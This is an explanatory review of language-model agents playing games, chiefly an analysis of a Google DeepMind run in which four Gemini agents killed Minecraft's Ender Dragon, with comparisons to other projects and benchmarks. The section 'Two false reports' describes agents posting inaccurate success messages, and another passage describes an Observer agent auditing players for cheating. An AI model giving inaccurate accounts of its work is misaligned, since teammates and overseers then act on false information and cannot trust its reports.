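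The explanation fits the examples, but other causes could produce the same behaviour. Trying to put a cube where there is already one looks more like poor planning than a lack of curiosity, and Ghugare and colleagues list planning as a separate problem. They also consider whether text is a bad way to present a spatial task, but point out that the agents solved easier tasks with as many as nine cubes. Those tasks may not have needed much reasoning about balance, though.

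The agents also had little reason to experiment, because they had only three time-limited attempts and the environment's instructions tell them to choose every action to help complete the structure. Telling an agent to use its first attempt only for experiments would be a simple way to check whether it is unable to explore or just needs to be asked, as Gemini 3 Pro did with its block order in MineCEraft.

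Later results from a different test, ARC-AGI-3, suggest that at least one newer model can learn well by interaction. The test consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

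Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The way a harness handles memory can therefore make a large difference to the same model's score, even when the rules are new. These games do not involve balancing cubes or steering a robot arm, so the scores cannot show how Astra would do at BuilderBench. But they are strong evidence against extending the March explanation to all later models.

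## Agents that defeat the Ender Dragon, September and October 2026

A single language-model agent killed the Ender Dragon in Minecraft on 15 September 2026, the same month that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. Fan and colleagues had set killing the dragon as a distant goal in MineDojo four years earlier. By mid-October two more projects had reported a kill. The three projects gave their agents very different tools and worlds, so the kills are not equally good evidence of what the models can do.

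### Three runs and a claim to be first

The agent of 15 September comes from Mine AI MCP, a project by AI Bengineering. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to tools.) Malde's agent, whose code repository dates from 20 September, uses one model to plan and another to choose actions. The repository's title, *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent*, suggests that one of them is GPT-6 Astra. The third project, by Faldor and colleagues, is from Google DeepMind. Their paper also describes the other two projects.

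| | Mine AI MCP | Malde's agent | Google DeepMind's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One Claude Opus 5 agent | A planner and an action-selection model | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents |
| Difficulty | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |
| Main advantage | 37 high-level tools | A fixed speedrun seed and no hostile monsters | Four players and weaker monsters |

Of the three agents, the Opus 5 agent faced the most dangerous monsters, and it played alone. But a high-level tool can contain part of the plan, as Voyager's `mineBlock` did, so how much credit the model deserves depends on what its 37 tools did. If one tool handled the whole dragon fight, for example, the model would only have had to decide when to start it.

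Peaceful difficulty removes most of the danger. It also removes blazes and Endermen, which supply the ingredients for Eyes of Ender, so the player needs another way into the End. A few seeds generate a stronghold whose portal already holds all twelve eyes. If Malde used one of these, the agent skipped a stage that took Google DeepMind's team nine hours.

Faldor and colleagues describe their run as, to their knowledge, "the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents" that uses only the standard Mineflayer library, without a pre-scouted seed or other game-specific tools written by people. Without these conditions, the claim would conflict with the two other kills that their paper describes. The condition on tools excludes the Opus 5 run, and the condition on seeds excludes Malde's. Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin are also game-specific tools that people wrote, so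 the claim allows those two and excludes only additional ones.

The claim is reasonable with those conditions. But the subheading of *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) includes only the first half of the sentence, so it reads as a claim to the first dragon kill of any kind.

### Four coding agents and one paragraph

Each of Google DeepMind's players was a copy of the same general coding agent, running on its own cloud machine. It had the tools that it uses for software work, including a code workspace, a command line, file editing and web search. The agents played Minecraft by repeating a short cycle:

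1. The agent writes a JavaScript program and sets a time limit, which is 60 seconds unless it chooses another.
2. A Mineflayer bot runs the program in the shared world.
3. The agent gets back whatever the program printed, any error, and the latest messages from the game's chat.
4. It works out what happened and writes the next program.

Chat messages arrive only with a program's output, so a player running a long program might not see an urgent warning until the program ends.

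The agents also had a permanent memory, part of it private and part readable by the whole team. When an agent's context (the text the model is working with) grew too long, the agent condensed it, so its instructions told it to save its current work and next steps in the memory first.

The instructions on how to play were one paragraph long, apart from a note about the team. The paragraph set the goal of defeating the dragon and added, "Any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode is permitted". The agents also received longer general instructions, the same for every environment, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons and report honestly. They were therefore following instructions when they kept notes, wrote helper functions and admitted mistakes, but no one had told them to divide into roles, store supplies in shared chests or recover each other's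 belongings.

A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the game without playing. Its job was to check the players' claims against the records and report any cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test. It found none, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it might overlook the same things they do.

### From a village to twelve Eyes of Ender

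The next table shows when the team first reached each stage. For comparison, the last column gives one human speedrunner's times, taken from PaceMan's *8:31 Completion by takachaaaaaaan* (2026).

| Stage | Gemini team (hours:minutes) | Speedrunner (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0:06 | |
| Iron tools | 0:14 | |
| Nether portal | 1:42 | 1:33 |
| Nether fortress | 2:57 | 4:24 |
| First ender pearls | 3:06 | |
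| First blaze rods | 4:17 | |
| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 | |
| Stronghold | 13:17 | 7:22 |
| The End | 13:33 | 7:40 |
| Tenth crystal destroyed | 26:34 | |
| Dragon killed | 27:14 | 8:31 |

The agents, named auratian, bulicame, gyldenia and janesick, began to organise after ten minutes. Janesick proposed a division of labour, auratian replied with a different one, and gyldenia answered "Copy that!". They soon settled on roles. Gyldenia collected supplies such as food and flint, janesick made iron tools, bulicame went underground to look for diamonds, and auratian worked on the Nether portal.

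The team was lucky to find 55 blocks of lava in a village, since players turn lava into obsidian. They had diamonds and a lit portal in under two hours. Scientific American reports that an expert takes 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, so the team was slower than an expert at this stage, but not by much.

The Nether took much longer. Three of the agents hunted Endermen there with a trick that human players also use. They built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and looked out at the Endermen. An Enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so the Endermen came to the shelters and could not get in. After five and a half hours the team had 15 pearls in a shared chest, more than enough for twelve eyes of ender.

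Getting blaze powder took them another five hours. Janesick found the fortress and the blazes, but burned to death while carrying twelve units of powder, enough for all the eyes. Another time, a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. Auratian posted a rule for avoiding such losses, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix.

The four players died 605 times in the just over 27 hours before the win, mostly because of monsters. That is about one death per player every 11 minutes. With each death the team loses time, and often equipment, but it keeps its buildings, its chests and everything it has written down.

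### Where the two lines cross

One throw of an Eye of Ender shows only the direction of the nearest stronghold. A second throw from somewhere else gives another line, and the stronghold should be near the point where the two lines cross. Janesick turned this method into a program that threw an eye and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds for up to four and a half seconds.

Minecraft measures east–west position as x and north–south position as z, with one block equal to one metre. The program describes each line by a starting point and a direction. For one of the throws, the line was

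```
x =   17.5   + 0.323733 · t
z = −164.526 − 0.946149 · t
```

where t is the distance along the line in blocks. The other throw gives two equations of the same form, with its own starting point and its own distance. Where the lines cross, they have the same x and the same z, so there are two equations for the two unknown distances. For the line above, the solution is t ≈ 1,280.4, which gives

```
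x =   17.5   + 0.323733 · 1,280.4 ≈    432
z = −164.526 − 0.946149 · 1,280.4 ≈ −1,376
```

The portal room was at x = 463 and z = −1,406. The estimate was about 43 blocks from the room, off by 31 blocks along one axis and 30 along the other.

Small errors in direction move the crossing point a long way if the lines are nearly parallel. Suppose a player throws the eyes from two places 200 metres apart, with the stronghold 1,280 metres ahead. The lines then meet at an angle of about 9 degrees, and an error of a tenth of a degree in one line moves the crossing point by about 15 metres. Janesick's program recorded each position to four decimal places and calculated a crossing only if the lines were not parallel.

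The measurement was probably off by less than 43 metres. Minecraft generates terrain in chunks 16 blocks wide, and both coordinates of the crossing point are multiples of 16 (27 × 16 and −86 × 16). A random point has a 1 in 256 chance of that. The game probably aims every eye at a corner of the chunk where the stronghold begins. If so, the calculation was correct to within about a block, and the 43 metres is the distance from that corner to the portal room.

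The crossing point doesn't show the depth of the room, which was far underground at a height of −30. But Mineflayer can detect blocks through rock, so an agent within range could have its program look for the portal directly.

Janesick had the answer 10 hours and 46 minutes into the run, three minutes after the team made its first eyes. The team needed another two and a half hours to get twelve eyes to the portal. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, eight metres from bulicame. The eyes would disappear after five minutes, so auratian and janesick each sent bulicame the exact location and the deadline. Bulicame picked them all up with two and a half minutes left.

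### Helper functions and a run counter

Before the win, the agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs, or one per player about every 2.4 minutes. Of these, 22% (roughly 600) ended in an error. An error usually does little harm with this interface, because the agent reads the error message and tries again, as Voyager did. A program that does the wrong thing without raising an error can be more dangerous.

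A program cannot write files, but it can leave values and functions in the bot's memory for later programs. The agents kept 146 of these, including 42 helper functions. One function kept the player afloat in water, another made the player walk for a limited time, and another counted items. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting. A function that works around it appears in 655 programs, written by all four agents.

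The most widely used helper solved a problem with time limits. When a program exceeds its limit, the agent gets control back, but parts of the old program may still be running. The player then has two programs giving it orders, one telling it to mine and the other to run away. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar problem in OpenKAGE when the agent forgot the word `await`. The Gemini agents dealt with it by using a counter. A simple version of the idea looks like this:

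```js
globalThis.run = (globalThis.run || 0) + 1
const myRun = globalThis.run
const isCancelled = () => globalThis.run !== myRun
```

Each new program adds one to the shared counter and stores the result as its own number. Any loop in the program repeatedly calls `isCancelled()`. Once a newer program has started, the stored number no longer matches the counter and the old loop stops. The loop that tracked the Eye of Ender calls a function named `isCancelled()`. More than half of all the programs (1,519) refer to the counter.

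Like Voyager's skill library, these functions save the agent from solving the same problem twice. But Voyager's harness decided which programs to store and retrieve, while the Gemini agents had to recognize for themselves that a function was worth keeping and then remember that it existed. The paper does not compare this run with one without helper functions, so it is unknown how much time the functions saved.

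### Two false reports

The agents also had to decide which chat messages to believe, since a message that an agent had written into a program in advance was a prediction and could be wrong. Auratian's program once announced a success that had not happened. Two minutes later, auratian explained that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had posted the message without checking whether it was true.

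The other case could have done the team more harm. Janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of blaze powder, and one second later it falsely reported that it was coming back with them. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes, which it could do because the game announces deaths in the same chat. If no one had noticed, the others might have waited at the chest for powder that had been destroyed or was lying on the ground in the Nether.

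Faldor and colleagues present these corrections as a habit the team developed, though its instructions also called for honest reporting. The two cases are encouraging, but they don't show what share of false reports the team caught. Measuring that would require comparing all 229 chat messages with the server's log.

### The healing crystals

The team entered the End after 13 hours and 33 minutes and killed the dragon 13 hours and 41 minutes later. The fight took about half of the run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The speedrunner's fight took 51 seconds, a tenth of a much shorter run.

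The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, they wrote rules for themselves, including never to wait on the platform where players arrive and to approach the dragon only while it is perched. Another rule was that they should all leave the End if the dragon got stuck, because the game unloads the End when no players are in it, and the dragon resets. The quickest way to leave was to jump into the void and die, which returns a player to its bed. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four agents did this within six minutes.

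These rules are sensible, but they did not solve the main problem, which was that the ten crystals on the pillars were still healing the dragon. About 21 hours into the run, more than seven hours after the team arrived, auratian pointed this out. It also found a way to reach the crystals without a pickaxe. A player could rise beside a pillar by placing dirt underfoot, punch the crystal to break it, and then dig down through the dirt. The team took another four hours and forty minutes to break every crystal, and gyldenia broke six of them. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal broke. Bulicame struck the final blow with 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

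Destroying the crystals let the agents make progress that they kept after dying, which they needed because they died every few minutes. While the crystals stood, any damage to the dragon could heal while the agents were dying and coming back, so they had to do nearly all of it in one go. But if an agent climbed a pillar, broke the crystal and then died, that crystal stayed destroyed.

### Did the agents know about the crystals?

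Gemini 4 Argon almost certainly had the fact about the crystals in its training data. Guides to the game explain it, and Faldor and colleagues say the model knows a great deal about Minecraft. The delay therefore looks like another example of the gap between knowing and doing that Paglieri and colleagues found in NetHack.

The same team used what it knew about Eyes of Ender within minutes. The difference may come from the cues in each situation. A player with an Eye of Ender obviously needs to find the stronghold next, and throwing the eye is the standard way to do it. In the End, the agents had many problems at once. They died on arrival, the dragon got stuck, and their attacks failed. The dragon's return to full health is a clue, but an agent has to look for its cause instead of treating it as another result of a failed attack.

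The agents may instead have known about the crystals all along but thought they could not reach them. Auratian's message about getting up without a pickaxe fits this explanation, since a team that keeps dying also keeps losing its tools. Or the agents may have been trying to win without destroying the crystals. Human speedrunners usually skip the crystals and set off explosions next to the dragon while it is perched, and the rule about approaching only a perched dragon would suit that plan.

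The logs contain every program and its output, every chat message, and every death. They can show when an agent first wrote about the crystals or acted on them, but not whether the model would have given the right answer at hour 14 if someone had asked it. An agent might also have considered the crystals earlier and rejected the idea without telling the others.

An experiment could show more clearly what the team's main problem was. The server saved the world every five minutes, so researchers could return to the moment when the team entered the End and start several new teams from there. Half of them would get one extra sentence saying that the crystals heal the dragon. If those teams won much sooner than the others, the main problem was failing to use that fact. If they did no better, the problem was more likely reaching the crystals or surviving long enough to try.

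If the team had started on the crystals at hour 14 and worked at the same speed, it would have finished after about 20 hours, seven hours sooner than it did. But the saving might have been smaller, because the team may have needed some of the failed attempts to learn how to stay alive in the End.

### What $520 bought

By the time they won, the players had made about 24,000 calls to the model, roughly nine per program. These calls used about 1.35 billion input tokens, 91% of which came from a cache at a lower price, and generated 16 million output tokens. The total comes to about $520 at Google's introductory list price and $1,040 at the standard price. Including the Observer and another day of play after the win, the session cost about $810 at the introductory price. For comparison, Liu and colleagues had estimated that each of their planned experiments with Voyager and GPT-4 would cost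 thousands of dollars.

Faldor and colleagues also compare the run with human times. The median player on the website HowLongToBeat takes 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, and the speedrun record on a random seed is under seven minutes. The agents' 27 hours are not directly comparable with either time, because four agents played and spent a combined 109 hours in the game. Each had a program running only about 40% of the time, so their combined actual play was about 44 hours.

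### How much the conditions helped

The agents had help that a human player doesn't get, including access to the game's internal state. Minecraft numbers each phase of the dragon's behaviour, and the agents' programs could read that number. They could therefore follow the rule "approach only while it perches" with a one-line check that was always right, whereas a person has to watch the dragon and judge whether it is about to land. The programs could also read the dragon's exact health, so the hours it took to work out why the dragon kept recovering are harder to excuse.

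The pathfinding plugin found routes through caves, around lava and back to the place where a player had died. Walking back by sight alone after 605 deaths would have taken far longer. In LiveCraft, no agent that used the screen and keyboard scored any points on the End portal or the dragon. The Gemini run is therefore strong evidence that these agents can write programs and keep to a goal for more than a day, but it tells us almost nothing about how they would play from the screen.

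Prior knowledge helped throughout, as the shelters and the stronghold calculation show. The agents could also have searched the web. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs contacted or referred to a website, and that no web source is mentioned in the chat or the Observer's report. This is only indirect evidence that the agents did not search, because the search tool was part of the coding agent and did not run through the Minecraft programs. However, the agents took seven hours to start on the crystals, which would be odd if they had searched for help during the fight.

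Easy difficulty reduced the damage from monsters, and the four players could recover each other's items. But the server restarted six times, and each restart could undo up to five minutes of play because it loaded the latest save.

The largest uncertainty is that this was a single run. It was the first one the researchers launched, so they did not pick it out of many failures. But one success is compatible with a wide range of success rates, since even a system that wins only one time in twenty could win on its first try. The success rate also depends on the time limit. With a limit of 20 hours, this run would have counted as a failure, as all ten crystals were still standing at that point.

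### Newer runs

The closest result to a repeat is Claude Opus 5.5's dragon kill in LiveCraft, published in November 2026. Opus 5.5 played alone with the macro tools, so its run is closer to Opus 5's September run than to the Gemini run. It adds to the evidence that a current model with high-level tools can finish the game, but it doesn't test whether four agents with plain Mineflayer would succeed again.

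Another team of agents did much worse at a vaguer task. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet report, describes an experiment at the start-up investor Y Combinator with 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol. In three hours, the agents failed to secure a lasting food supply. They quickly formed hierarchies, invented jobs such as "sole fertilizer operator", and asked permission for trivial actions. After the first deaths, they tended to huddle in shelters, even though they could come back to life.

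The Gemini agents, by contrast, died hundreds of times and carried on. The comparison can't show that Gemini 4 Argon is better at teamwork, because the groups differed in size and the experiments in length. The goal may also have mattered, because agents that have to kill a dragon can tell whether they have succeeded and can see that hiding won't kill it. Agents whose goal is a "thriving civilization" have no such test, and might think they are helping by staying in their shelters.
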